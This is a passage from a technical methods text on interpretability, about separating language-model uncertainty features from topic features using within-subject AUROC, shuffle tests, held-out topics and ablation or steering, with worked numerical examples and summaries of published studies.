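For a yes-or-no description, the share of correct pairs equals the balanced accuracy. Feature A is active on 57 questions, of which 37 have high entropy, and inactive on 63, of which 40 have low entropy. The description "questions the model is unsure of" therefore scores (37/57 + 40/63) / 2 ≈ 0.642 for feature A.

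| Description | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics questions | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Questions the model is unsure of | 0.642 | 0.854 |
| Questions about hypothesis testing | 0.926 | 0.618 |

Feature A is active on 90% of hypothesis-testing questions, whether or not the model is unsure. It appears linked to uncertainty because hypothesis testing is harder for the model than other parts of statistics. If the only topic description were "statistics questions", uncertainty would seem to explain the feature better, so the labeller has to give the most specific topic it can.

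Feature B is active on 80% of the high-entropy questions and 10% of the low-entropy ones, both in hypothesis testing and in the rest of statistics. A researcher who relied on the public labels would keep feature A and discard feature B, although only B tracks uncertainty within statistics. Whether B is an uncertainty feature depends on how it behaves in other subjects.

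## Testing a feature within one topic

In the constructed case, feature B was more active on statistics questions that the model was unsure of than on those it was sure of. The central check for a candidate feature makes this kind of comparison in every subject and combines the results. For each question, the researcher needs the subject, the feature's activation and whether the model's answer was wrong:

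1. Score each question by the error rate of its subject and compute the AUROC. This is the topic-only baseline.
2. Compute the feature's AUROC within each subject. Average the results, weighting each subject by its number of pairs of one wrong and one right answer.
3. Shuffle the error labels within each subject many times and recompute the average, to see how often chance does as well.
4. Predict errors from the subject alone, then from the subject and the feature together, and compare the two on new questions.

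The procedure is worth repeating with high and low entropy in place of wrong and right answers, because an uncertainty feature tracks the model's uncertainty rather than its errors.

### The topic-only baseline

In the earlier two-subject example, the baseline gives every statistics question a score of 0.5 and every geography question 0.1. This ranks the questions exactly as the statistics feature does, so the baseline's AUROC is also 0.738. An overall AUROC no higher than the baseline's is no evidence that a feature tracks anything but topic.

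The error rates should come from a separate set of questions. If each subject's error rate instead comes from the same questions, leaving out only the one being scored, a wrong statistics answer gets a score of 249/499 and a right one gets 250/499. Every wrong answer then ranks below every right answer on the same subject. In the example, this lowers the baseline from 0.738 to 0.536, which makes almost any feature look good by comparison. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) describes the same effect for repeated attempts at mathematics problems.

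A baseline of this kind can be hard to beat. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that predict whether an AI agent will fail at a task. Published AUROCs for these systems are often between 0.85 and 0.94. On one set of coding tasks, a score based only on how often the same model had failed at the same task reached 0.945, but it could not distinguish failed from successful attempts at a single task.

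### Pairs within and between subjects

Let *P*ₛ and *N*ₛ be the numbers of wrong and right answers in subject *s*, and *A*ₛ the feature's AUROC within it. The pair-weighted average is:

$$A_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_s P_s N_s A_s}{\sum_s P_s N_s}$$

The overall AUROC combines this with the AUROC for pairs from different subjects:

$$A = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{between}}, \qquad w = \frac{\sum_s P_s N_s}{\left(\sum_s P_s\right)\left(\sum_s N_s\right)}$$

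Of the 210,000 pairs in the example, 62,500 lie within statistics and 22,500 within geography, so *w* is 85,000/210,000, or about 0.40. The statistics feature scores 0.5 on these pairs and 0.9 on the other 125,000, for a weighted average of 0.738.

Suppose a third feature responds to both topic and error. In statistics, it is active on 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. In geography, it is active on 20% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Its AUROC is 0.65 within statistics and 0.55 within geography, and the pair-weighted average is 0.624. The table compares it with the statistics feature and the uncertainty feature from the earlier example.

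| Feature | Overall AUROC | Between subjects | Within subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics feature | 0.738 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| Mixed feature | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.624 |
| Uncertainty feature | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

The mixed feature has the lowest overall AUROC, below the topic-only baseline, but unlike the statistics feature, it carries information about which statistics answers are wrong.

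The overall ranking also depends on the mix of questions. With 900 statistics questions, 100 geography questions and the same accuracies, the statistics feature's AUROC would drop to 0.572 and the mixed feature's only to 0.662. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) shows that even a score with the higher AUROC within every group can have the lower AUROC overall under some mixes.

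With more subjects, the overall AUROC depends even less on comparisons within a subject. If MMLU's 57 subjects had equal sizes and accuracies, only one pair in 57 would come from a single subject. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports a more extreme case with repeated answers to the same questions, where only about 1% of pairs compared answers to the same question. A logit-based measure of certainty had an AUROC of 0.799 overall but only 0.583 on those pairs.

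Comparing questions within one subject holds the topic roughly constant while the questions vary. Comparing several answers to the same question is a stricter control, but it cannot test a feature read at the final prompt token. Every attempt has the same prompt, so the feature has the same activation each time, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5 even if it tracks uncertainty perfectly.

The weighting gives a subject with twice as many questions four times the weight at the same accuracy, so it makes sense to report the unweighted average as well (0.60 for the mixed feature). Each subject's AUROC also matters, since 0.7 in one subject and 0.3 in another can average to 0.5.

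### Shuffling errors within subjects

To test whether an average such as 0.624 could arise by chance, the researcher shuffles the error labels among the questions of each subject. This preserves each subject's error rate but breaks any link between the feature and errors within it. If *b* of *B* shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is:

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

For the mixed feature, the averages from shuffled labels have a standard deviation of about 0.0175 around 0.5. The observed 0.624 is seven standard deviations above chance, so with 10,000 shuffles the p-value would almost certainly be 0.0001, the lowest possible. The statistics feature scores exactly 0.5 in every shuffle, so its p-value is 1. Shuffling labels across the whole data set would be a mistake because it would also break the link between subject and error, so the statistics feature would easily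 pass the test.

Shuffling the labels only within subjects does not return the overall AUROC to 0.5. The statistics feature would keep its 0.738 in every shuffle. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a study of eye movements, reports that one measure still had an average AUROC of 0.71 after correctness labels were shuffled within each computer program, because the measure reflected which program people were reading. A researcher who uses the overall AUROC should therefore compare it with the shuffled values, not with 0.5.

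Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give a formula for the standard deviation of the shuffled average when there are no ties:

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_s P_s N_s (P_s+N_s+1)/12}}{\sum_s P_s N_s}$$

The smallest AUROC that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time is about 0.5 + 2.8σ, where σ is the standard error of the AUROC. Half of MMLU has about 123 questions per subject, and Llama-3.1-8B gets roughly 47 of them wrong. If accuracy is the same in every subject, the smallest detectable AUROC is about 0.65 within one subject and 0.52 across all 57. A Bonferroni correction for 32,768 features raises the 0.52 to about 0.54.

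These limits matter because single features predict correctness only weakly. The largest correlation with correctness that Cho and colleagues found was 0.238, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64 if activations are normally distributed and there are equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. A test in one subject would often miss even that feature. More accurate models are harder to test because they make fewer errors. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measured how well the confidence of 33 models predicted their errors on MMLU. It grouped the subjects into six domains and had a median of 20 errors per model-domain pair.

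### What the feature adds to the subject

The remaining step tests whether the feature helps someone who already knows the subject. A logistic regression can predict the probability *p* of a wrong answer from a separate constant αₛ for each subject and the feature's activation *f*:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_s + \beta f$$

Fixing β at zero reduces this to the topic-only model. In the example, adding the statistics feature does not improve the topic-only model, but adding the mixed feature raises the AUROC from 0.738 to 0.788 and lowers the Brier score from 0.170 to 0.158. Adding the uncertainty feature instead raises the AUROC to 0.819 and lowers the Brier score to 0.146.

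Both models have to include the subject. The mixed feature alone has an AUROC of 0.681, and the baseline has 0.738, so subtracting the baseline's score from the feature's would wrongly suggest that the feature adds nothing. *Conditional probing* (2021) makes this argument for representations in general. If both predictors have the baseline information, a representation gains nothing by supplying it again.

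Both AUROC and the Brier score are worth reporting, because a better ranking does not guarantee better probabilities. On one set of agent tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failure from how often other attempts at the same task had failed. Adding information about the current attempt raised the AUROC from 0.894 to 0.923, but the Brier score stayed at 0.103.

### Splitting the covariance

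The covariance between a feature and error also has a part within topics and a part between them. With *e* equal to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(f,e) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(f,e \mid s)\big] + \operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid s],\, \mathbb{E}[e \mid s]\big)$$

The within-topic part is the average of the covariances inside each topic. The between-topic part depends only on each topic's average activation and error rate. For the mixed feature, the covariance is 0.075 within statistics and 0.009 within geography, which average to 0.042. Its average activation is 0.45 in statistics and 0.11 in geography, and the error rates are 0.5 and 0.1. Because the two topics are equally large, the between-topic part is a quarter of the difference in activation times the difference in error rate, or 0.34 × 0.4 / 4 = 0.034.

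| Feature | Within topics | Between topics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics feature | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Mixed feature | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.076 |
| Uncertainty feature | 0.068 | 0.016 | 0.084 |

Even the uncertainty feature has a between-topic part, because it is active more often on wrong answers and statistics questions have more of them. A between-topic part is therefore no reason to reject a feature if the within-topic part is clearly above zero.

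The split works the same way with entropy in place of *e*, and it then uses every question, including those with intermediate entropy. Unlike the AUROC, the split depends on the scale of the activations, so a few very large values can dominate it.

### Supplying the answer in the prompt

These comparisons all use different questions, which may differ in more than the model's uncertainty. A paired test keeps the question the same and lowers the uncertainty by supplying the answer. For example, the researcher puts "Note: the Suez Canal opened in 1869." before the invented question about the canal, which should lower the entropy from 1.28 to nearly zero. The activation of an uncertainty feature should fall too, but that of a topic feature should not, because the question is still about the canal.

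The note also lengthens the prompt, repeats one of the options, adds words about the topic, and lets the model copy the answer instead of recalling it. A feature's activation might fall for any of these reasons, so each question also needs a control note in the same form that does not give the answer. "Note: the American Museum of Natural History was founded in 1869." keeps the year, and "Note: Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal in 1956." keeps the topic. A control note may still influence the model, so the researcher has to measure the entropy again with each one.

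The table shows invented averages for questions the model is unsure of. The last column is for a feature that is active only when the prompt has no note.

| Note before the question | Entropy | Uncertainty feature | Topic feature | No-note feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Control | 1.05 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Right answer | 0.10 | 1.0 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| Wrong answer | 0.15 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 0.5 |

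The relevant difference is between the control note and the answer note. It is 4.8 for the uncertainty feature and zero for the no-note feature. Without the control, the no-note feature would seem to track uncertainty, because it falls from 4.0 to 0.5 when the prompt includes the answer. To get a p-value, the researcher can randomly flip the sign of each question's difference between the two notes and recompute the average many times.

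Giving the model a note with a wrong answer helps separate uncertainty from error. If the model follows the note, its entropy falls but its answer is wrong, so a feature that tracks uncertainty should become less active and a feature that tracks error should not.

Questions that the model already answers confidently are another control. The answer note lets the model copy instead of recall on these questions too, but the entropy of its answers is already low and can't fall much. If a feature's activation falls as much on confident questions as on uncertain ones, the feature is probably responding to the note and not to the change in uncertainty. None of the studies cited in this section has applied this paired test to SAE features.

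### Easier and harder subtopics

A topic feature can still pass the within-subject test, because a single subject also has easier and harder subtopics. In the constructed case, feature A, which responded to hypothesis testing, would pass the test in statistics as a whole, at about three standard deviations above chance. But its AUROC for high entropy is 0.5 both within hypothesis testing and within the rest of statistics, while feature B's is 0.85 in both.

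A researcher can repeat the test with finer categories, either by using the data set's own tags or by grouping questions with similar embeddings. Broad categories such as "science" are a poor substitute. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, the average correlation between the AUROC of models' confidence in one subject and in another was 0.173, whether the two subjects came from the same domain or from different ones.

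But finer categories leave fewer pairs. Guo and colleagues' narrow evaluation groups had at most 11 prompts each. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends reporting results against a series of increasingly detailed baselines when no single one is clearly right. For exam questions, the baselines could use the subject, then the subtopic, then the subtopic with the question's length and format.

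Another option is a text-only predictor, which estimates the chance of an error from the question's wording alone. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* trains one on question embeddings from a small, 22.7-million-parameter model, which is assumed to know too little to answer the questions itself. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, it predicted whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.826. A probe on Llama's own activations reached 0.888, so most of the probe's apparent skill could be obtained from the question's text.

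On other data sets, the model's activations have a larger advantage over the question text in predicting false answers. In *FactCheckmate* (2024), classifiers given only the questions were close to 50% accurate, while those given the model's activations were more than 70% accurate. Because this advantage varies by data set, the text-only predictor has to be trained and tested on the same questions as the feature.

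To apply this control to an SAE feature, the researcher replaces the subject constants in the logistic regression with the text-only prediction and tests whether the feature still helps. Bulut ran a similar test on two small models solving mathematics problems. His baseline used the topic, a human rating of difficulty, simple statistics of the text and which model was answering. It predicted success with an AUROC of 0.83, and adding 15 measurements from the start of the model's reasoning raised this to 0.85. The 95% interval for the change ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so the result is consistent with either no benefit or a moderate one.

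A text-only predictor can also be too strict a baseline, because a question's wording shows its difficulty as well as its topic. If a question is hard for nearly every model, the predictor can learn this, and an uncertainty feature that correctly responds to the question then shows no improvement over the predictor. The problem grows with the size of the predictor. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), a version of Qwen2.5-72B trained to predict correctness on MMLU was more accurate about Llama3-70B's answers than Llama3-70B itself. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) found that a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% over another model's on factual questions where the models disagreed, and none in mathematical reasoning.

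A feature that improves on a strong text-only predictor probably carries information specific to the model. A feature that does not improve on it may still be an uncertainty feature if its activation varies with entropy within subtopics and falls in the paired test.

### When the model uses topic to set its confidence

Another objection is that topic and uncertainty may not be separate inside the model. A person who knows they are weak at statistics may hedge on every statistics question. Similarly, a statistics feature could raise a language model's entropy on all such questions by about the same amount. The feature would then both track topic and influence the model's uncertainty.

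The within-subject tests show only whether the feature distinguishes between questions on the same subject, so they do not rule out that it affects the model's confidence about statistics in general. A feature that does not distinguish between those questions is still a topic feature as defined here, even if it has that effect.

A researcher can also measure how much of the model's uncertainty differs between subjects in the first place. Garg defines a "floor" for what simple information *O* already reveals about a quantity *T*:

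$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}$$

Here *T* is the answer entropy and *O* is the subject, so the floor is the share of the variance in entropy that lies between subjects. The geography and statistics data don't include entropies, but the same calculation works for errors. Their variance is 0.21 overall and 0.17 on average within a subject, so the floor is 1 − 0.17/0.21 ≈ 0.19. The higher the floor for entropy, the less variation is left within subjects for an uncertainty feature to explain. If the floor were 0.8, only a fifth of the variance would be left.

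If a statistics feature only sets the model's general level of confidence in the subject, it should stay active in the paired test when the prompt supplies the answer, even though the entropy falls. To find out whether the model uses the feature to set its confidence, a researcher has to change the feature's activation on statistics questions and see whether the entropy changes.

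## Testing a feature on topics it was not chosen on

In the constructed case, feature B tracked the model's uncertainty within statistics. An uncertainty feature also has to do this in other subjects, such as law or geography. To test that, a researcher chooses the feature on some subjects and scores it on the rest:

1. Divide the subjects into a selection group and a held-out group.
2. Search for features using only the selection group. Fix the chosen feature's sign (whether a higher activation means more or less uncertainty) and the threshold above which a question counts as uncertain.
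3. In each held-out subject, compute the feature's AUROC with the fixed sign and its balanced accuracy at the fixed threshold.

A researcher who chooses a feature's sign after seeing the test results always gets an AUROC of at least 0.5. If the standard error is 0.05, a feature unrelated to uncertainty then averages 0.54.

The threshold matters because activations can change in size between subjects. Suppose a feature has an activation of 6 on uncertain statistics questions and 3 on confident ones, so the researcher sets the threshold at 4.5. In law, the activations are 3 and 1. The feature still tracks uncertainty there, with an AUROC of 1, but a detector with that threshold would miss every uncertain law question, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

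A researcher can also leave out each subject in turn and repeat the search on the rest. If the search returns a different feature each time, the average score measures how well the search works, not how well any one feature does.

### What failure looks like

Suppose a search across several subjects picks a feature for mathematical notation because the model does badly on statistics. The feature is inactive on law questions and equally active on every physics question, so its AUROC is 0.5 in both subjects.

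Pooling the held-out subjects would hide this failure. If half of the physics answers and a tenth of the law answers were wrong, as in the earlier two-subject example, the feature's overall AUROC for error would again be 0.738. The researcher therefore has to score each held-out subject separately.

An uncertainty feature tied to one domain fails in a similar way. The table gives invented AUROCs for high entropy.

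| Feature | Statistics (selection) | Physics (held out) | Law (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical notation | 0.50 | 0.50, always active | 0.50, never active |
| Uncertainty about statistics only | 0.85 | 0.50, never active | 0.50, never active |
| Uncertainty in general | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Scores within statistics distinguish the notation feature from the feature for uncertainty about statistics, but held-out scores do not. Ranking features by their scores within statistics would put the domain-specific feature above the general one.

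### Known and unknown entities

The strongest evidence for features that work across topics comes from Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They collected about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They studied Gemma 2 2B and 9B with Gemma Scope, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

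Their separation score for feature *j* and entity type *t* is the share of unknown entities on which the feature is active, minus the share of known ones, read at the last token of the name:

$$s_{j,t} = f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{known}}_{j,t}$$

They chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four types:

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \, \min_t \, s_{j,t}$$

The same rule with the sign reversed gives a known-entity feature. Suppose one feature scores 0.9 for players, 0.8 for films, 0.7 for cities and 0.1 for songs, and another scores 0.5, 0.45, 0.6 and 0.4. The first has the higher average, but the rule picks the second because its lowest score is 0.4, compared with 0.1 for the first. A topic feature for songs is active on known and unknown songs alike, so its score for songs is zero and the rule cannot pick it. The search therefore tests features within each topic.

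In Gemma 2 2B, the separation scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The features that worked best for all four types were in the middle layers. As a further check, Ferrando and colleagues used 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff:

| Share of songs on which the feature is active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |
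| Known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The difference is in the expected direction for every model, but the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on only 53% of the unknown songs. Even if it were never active on a known song, its AUROC would be only (1 + 0.53) / 2 ≈ 0.77. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data.

These songs are new entities, but their topic is not new, because Ferrando and colleagues chose the features using songs, players, films and cities. They also show examples with other names, such as companies, monuments and invented places, but give no scores for them. A stricter test on the same data would be to choose a feature using players, films and cities, score it on songs, and then repeat this with each of the other types held out in turn.

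They also tested whether the features affect refusals in the chat versions of the models. When they added the unknown-entity feature's direction to the residual-stream vector, scaled to about twice that vector's typical length, Gemma 2 2B refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing the direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama. In one example, Gemma refused to give a birth date for a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, but made one up after steering with the known-entity feature.

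Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced both the separation and the strong steering effect in Gemma 2 2B. But when they set the unknown-entity feature to values that occur on ordinary prompts, refusals barely changed. The steering results are therefore weak evidence that the model normally uses the feature to decide whether to answer. The separation across entity types does not depend on the steering results.

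### Recognising a name and being unsure of an answer

Even an entity feature that perfectly tracked whether the model recognises a name would not measure its uncertainty about the answer. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the name comes before the words that specify the fact. These models attend only to earlier tokens, so the feature's activation on the name would be the same if the sentence continued "has a running time of", even though the model may be sure of the director and unsure of the running time. The model may also fail to recognise a small town but correctly guess its country from the sound of the name. Many exam questions, such as those about hypothesis testing, contain no names.

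On web text, Ferrando and colleagues found no substantial correlation between their entity features and the entropy of the next token. Correlations with the probability of the current token were at most 0.067, and they conclude that predictability doesn't explain the features. However, a rare feature can't have a large correlation with something that varies on every token. The known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on 0.6% of tokens. If it were either on or off, a correlation of 0.067 would mean that the tokens where it is active are about 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. The correlation for the unknown-entity feature in the same model was zero.

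A second search in the same work came closer to finding a feature that tracks uncertainty. Ferrando and colleagues read features at the last token before the answer, left out refusals, and compared correct with incorrect answers. They ranked features by the *t*-statistic (the difference in means divided by its standard error), again using each feature's lowest value across entity types. The best feature in the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model, predicted errors on films, cities and songs with an AUROC of 0.732. They left out players because the model refused almost all of those questions. In web text, the feature is active on phrases such as "for reasons unknown" and "remains under investigation".

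This feature is a good candidate for an uncertainty feature, but its AUROC of 0.732 was computed over all the questions together. If the model makes more mistakes on songs than on cities, some of that score may come from comparing songs with cities. Computing the AUROC separately for each type would show whether it does.

### Answerability across data sets

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, found much less consistent transfer. They searched an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model for features that separate answerable from unanswerable questions, using Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 features at layers 20 and 31. They chose the features on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and fitted a scale and a constant to each. They then tested the features on four other data sets without refitting. The table shows the results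 at layer 31.

| Test set | Examples | Why a question is unanswerable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 1,800 | The passage lacks the answer | Accuracy about 0.8 for the best features, 0.9 for a linear probe |
| IDK | 484 | The passage lacks the answer | A few features match the probe |
| BoolQ | 2,000 | A yes-or-no question comes with the wrong passage | Poor |
| Equation | 2,000 | The expression contains an unknown variable | Several features and the probe do well |
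| Celebrity | 600 | The question is about an invented person | A few features do fairly well, the probe does badly |

The linear probes, trained on the residual stream, did better than single features on SQuAD but were unreliable on other data sets. When Heindrich and colleagues trained ten probes on different random samples of SQuAD, the probes' accuracy on those other sets varied widely. For both methods, high accuracy on the selection data is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy on other data.

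The problem seems to lie more in the search than in the SAE. When Heindrich and colleagues chose features separately on each data set, the best one was always more than 80% accurate. But at layer 20, the search on SQuAD had not found the features that worked well on BoolQ, Equation and Celebrity. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other data sets.

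The failures are harder to interpret because the data sets differ in format as well as subject, although rewording the SQuAD prompt in five ways made little difference. Accuracy also depends on the fitted threshold, so a feature could score badly on BoolQ even if it ranked the questions well. An AUROC for each data set would measure the ranking separately from the threshold. Answerability also differs from uncertainty, since a model can be unsure of an answer that is in the passage.

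### Comparisons with simple probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with logistic regression on the original activations of Gemma-2-9B. They changed the test examples for eight classification tasks, for instance by translating them or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression generally performed better than the SAE probes on the changed examples.

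One feature that Kantamneni and colleagues studied detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC on French translations was only 0.64 because it did not activate at all on the French phrase. They also tried removing features that a language model classified as irrelevant to the task. This raised the AUROC on changed examples by 0.024 and 0.052 in two of the three tasks they examined, much less than the drop they wanted to explain. They conclude that SAE probes fail mainly because the relevant features do not transfer. Most of these tasks changed the language or style of the text and none was about uncertainty, so the results show only that an excellent score on the selection data can be misleading.

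Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, later tested error prediction directly, using individual neurons rather than SAE features in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each classifier to predict errors in one of six domains (general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and code) and tested it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 in the training domain and 0.563 in the others.

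Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains involve different neurons. But the task changed along with the domain. The finance questions ask for the sentiment of a sentence, and the code questions ask whether a program has a security flaw. The change of task could produce a large drop even if the model had a general uncertainty signal. Suppose a model calls almost every program safe. Its errors are then the unsafe programs, so a classifier can predict them by detecting security flaws, but detecting security flaws doesn't help with legal questions. The 0.563 is still above chance, with a 95% interval from 0.545 to 0.581, so a weak shared signal is possible.

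*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) finds that the design of an uncertainty probe makes little difference to how well it transfers, except that linear probes can be substantially less robust. A possible reason, from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), is that when a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, the boundary between two classes can be curved in activation space, so a linear probe may fail on new combinations of concepts.

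Some results favour SAEs. *HalluSAE* (2026) attributes its better hallucination detection partly to SAE features being more robust than raw activation statistics when the domain changes. In image models, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) finds that SAE features transfer better than the original embeddings. The evidence therefore doesn't show that SAE features always transfer worse than other methods, and researchers have to test transfer for each feature.

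### A search within medicine

In a hackathon project, a team trained classifiers to detect medical questions that led Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to hallucinate. The classifiers used features from an SAE for one layer of the model, made by the interpretability company Goodfire. Accuracy was only about 60% on data with roughly equal numbers of questions that did and did not lead to hallucination. Because the project covered only medical questions, it leaves unknown whether the same features would detect hallucination on other topics.

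The team also applied a version of Ferrando and colleagues' approach to disease names and descriptions. No feature was active almost exclusively on diseases the model did not know, though some of the more promising ones had labels such as "The assistant needs clarification". Steering with a feature labelled "Medical imaging techniques and procedures" reduced hallucinations by about 6% at one strength and greatly increased them at others. That label names a topic, so the feature would probably be inactive on legal questions, whereas a clarification feature might work as well on them as on medical ones. The team did not test any of the features outside medicine.

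### Transfer that comes from wording

A feature can also pass a transfer test for the wrong reason, if the selection and held-out data share a shortcut. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives an example from SelfAware and KUQ, two datasets that each contain answerable and unanswerable questions. In both, the answerable questions come from existing collections of factual questions, while the unanswerable ones were written separately. A classifier based only on which words a question contains separates the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.94 in each dataset. Trained on one dataset, it still scores 0.89 to 0.91 on the other.

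A feature that responds to the style of the unanswerable questions could therefore transfer between these data sets without tracking the model's knowledge. After removing the part of the model's activations that the words could predict, the study still found a signal within SelfAware, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92, but it leaves unresolved whether the model represents such unknowns separately. Testing a word-based classifier on the same held-out topics as the feature would show how much transfer wording alone can produce.

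### Choosing the held-out topics

One held-out topic is not enough, because a feature may do well on it by chance. If a feature has no relation to uncertainty and its AUROC is equally likely to fall above or below 0.5 in each topic, the chance that it falls above 0.5 in all of five topics is 1/32, or about 3%. With four topics, the chance is about 6%. This assumes that the topics are independent, so they should be unlike one another. High-school physics and college physics, for example, are separate subjects in MMLU but share many topic features, so a researcher should put them in the same group.

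Each topic also needs enough errors. If a topic has *P* wrong answers, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is at least about:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{12P}}$$

With 30 wrong answers, the smallest detectable AUROC, by the same standard as in the within-topic test, is about 0.65, however many right answers there are. With 100 wrong and 200 right answers, it is about 0.60. A subject in which the model makes few mistakes is therefore of little use for this test, even if it differs from all the other subjects. Comparing high with low entropy, instead of wrong with right answers, reduces this problem because the researcher can set the thresholds separately in each subject.

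Changing the subject and the format one at a time helps identify why a feature fails. Holding out subjects within one benchmark keeps the format constant, so a failure is more likely to come from the subject. But a feature that responds to the format, or to the choice between letters, can still pass this test. A second test with open-ended questions would detect such a feature, but the transfer from MMLU to ARC-Challenge and RACE described earlier would not, because all three have letters as answers.

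The lowest AUROC among the held-out topics is partly a result of chance. If a feature's true AUROC is 0.60 in each of six topics and each estimate has a standard error of 0.04, the lowest of the six estimates will be about 0.55 on average.

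## Changing a feature's value and watching the answer

A feature can track the model's uncertainty in every subject without affecting the answers. To test whether the model uses a feature, a researcher changes the feature's activation while the model processes a question and measures how the answer probabilities change. Setting the activation to zero or to its mean is called ablation, and raising it by a chosen amount is called steering.

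### The update formula

Let *r* be the residual-stream vector at a token, *a* the feature's activation there and *d* its direction. To give the feature a new activation τ, the researcher replaces *r* with:

$$r' = r + (\tau - a)\,d$$

The later layers then run as usual on the new vector. Everything the SAE fails to capture stays unchanged, as it did when Patel and colleagues suppressed features.

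Zero ablation sets a feature's activation to τ = 0, and mean ablation sets it to the feature's average activation over many questions. Steering sets it to τ = *a* + λσ, where *a* is the original activation, σ is the standard deviation of the feature's activation and λ sets the strength. Suppose a feature has an activation of 6 on a question, a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Zero ablation changes the activation by −6, mean ablation by −4, and steering with λ = 2 by +3.

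Zero ablation has no effect on a token where the feature is inactive, while mean ablation raises the feature's activation there. The size of a steering edit also depends on how often the feature is active. A feature with an activation of 10 on 0.13% of questions and 0 on the rest has a standard deviation of 0.36, so steering by λ = 4 standard deviations adds only 1.4. If the same feature were active on 58% of questions, its standard deviation would be 4.9 and the same λ would add almost 20.

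### Why a change in entropy is not enough

Removing a topic feature can also make the model less sure. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a statistics question a probability of 0.85 and each of the other three options 0.05, for an entropy of 0.59. If a statistics feature helps the model recall the relevant formula, setting it to zero might lower the right answer's probability to 0.55 and raise each of the others to 0.15, which would increase the entropy to 1.18. Entropy would rise this much only because the model had lost information about the subject.

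Entropy can also fall for this reason. If the feature had favoured a wrong option that sounds statistical, the probabilities might go from 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05 to 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, which lowers the entropy from 1.02 to 0.87. A change in either direction could therefore come from a topic feature.

Comparing effects across subjects is more informative. The table gives the expected effect of zero-ablating four kinds of feature, assuming the researcher first found each on statistics questions.

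| What the feature does | Entropy, unsure statistics questions | Entropy, unsure law questions | Accuracy in statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks uncertainty and makes the model less sure | Falls | Falls | Little change |
| Gives the model information about statistics | Rises or falls | No change | Usually falls |
| Lowers confidence on all statistics questions | Falls | No change | Little change |
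| Tracks uncertainty but does not affect the answer | No change | No change | No change |

Removing the two topic features has no effect on law questions because the features are inactive there. Steering upward could still have an effect, because adding a statistics feature's direction to a law question gives the model false information about the subject, which could make it less sure. An effect across subjects is therefore better evidence that a feature tracks uncertainty when it comes from removing activations that occur naturally. Steering edits can also be large. Those that made Gemma refuse questions about unknown entities were about twice as long as the residual-stream vector.

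Among statistics questions, a feature that tracks uncertainty is hard to tell from one that lowers confidence on every question. The second has about the same activation whether answer entropy is low or high, so ablating it should also affect the low-entropy questions, but their entropy can't fall far. Including questions with intermediate entropy, or raising the feature on low-entropy questions by an amount that occurs naturally, helps distinguish the two.

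A feature in the last row of the table can still be an uncertainty feature, because uncertainty features are defined by what their activation tracks, not by their effect on the answer.

### Controls for an intervention

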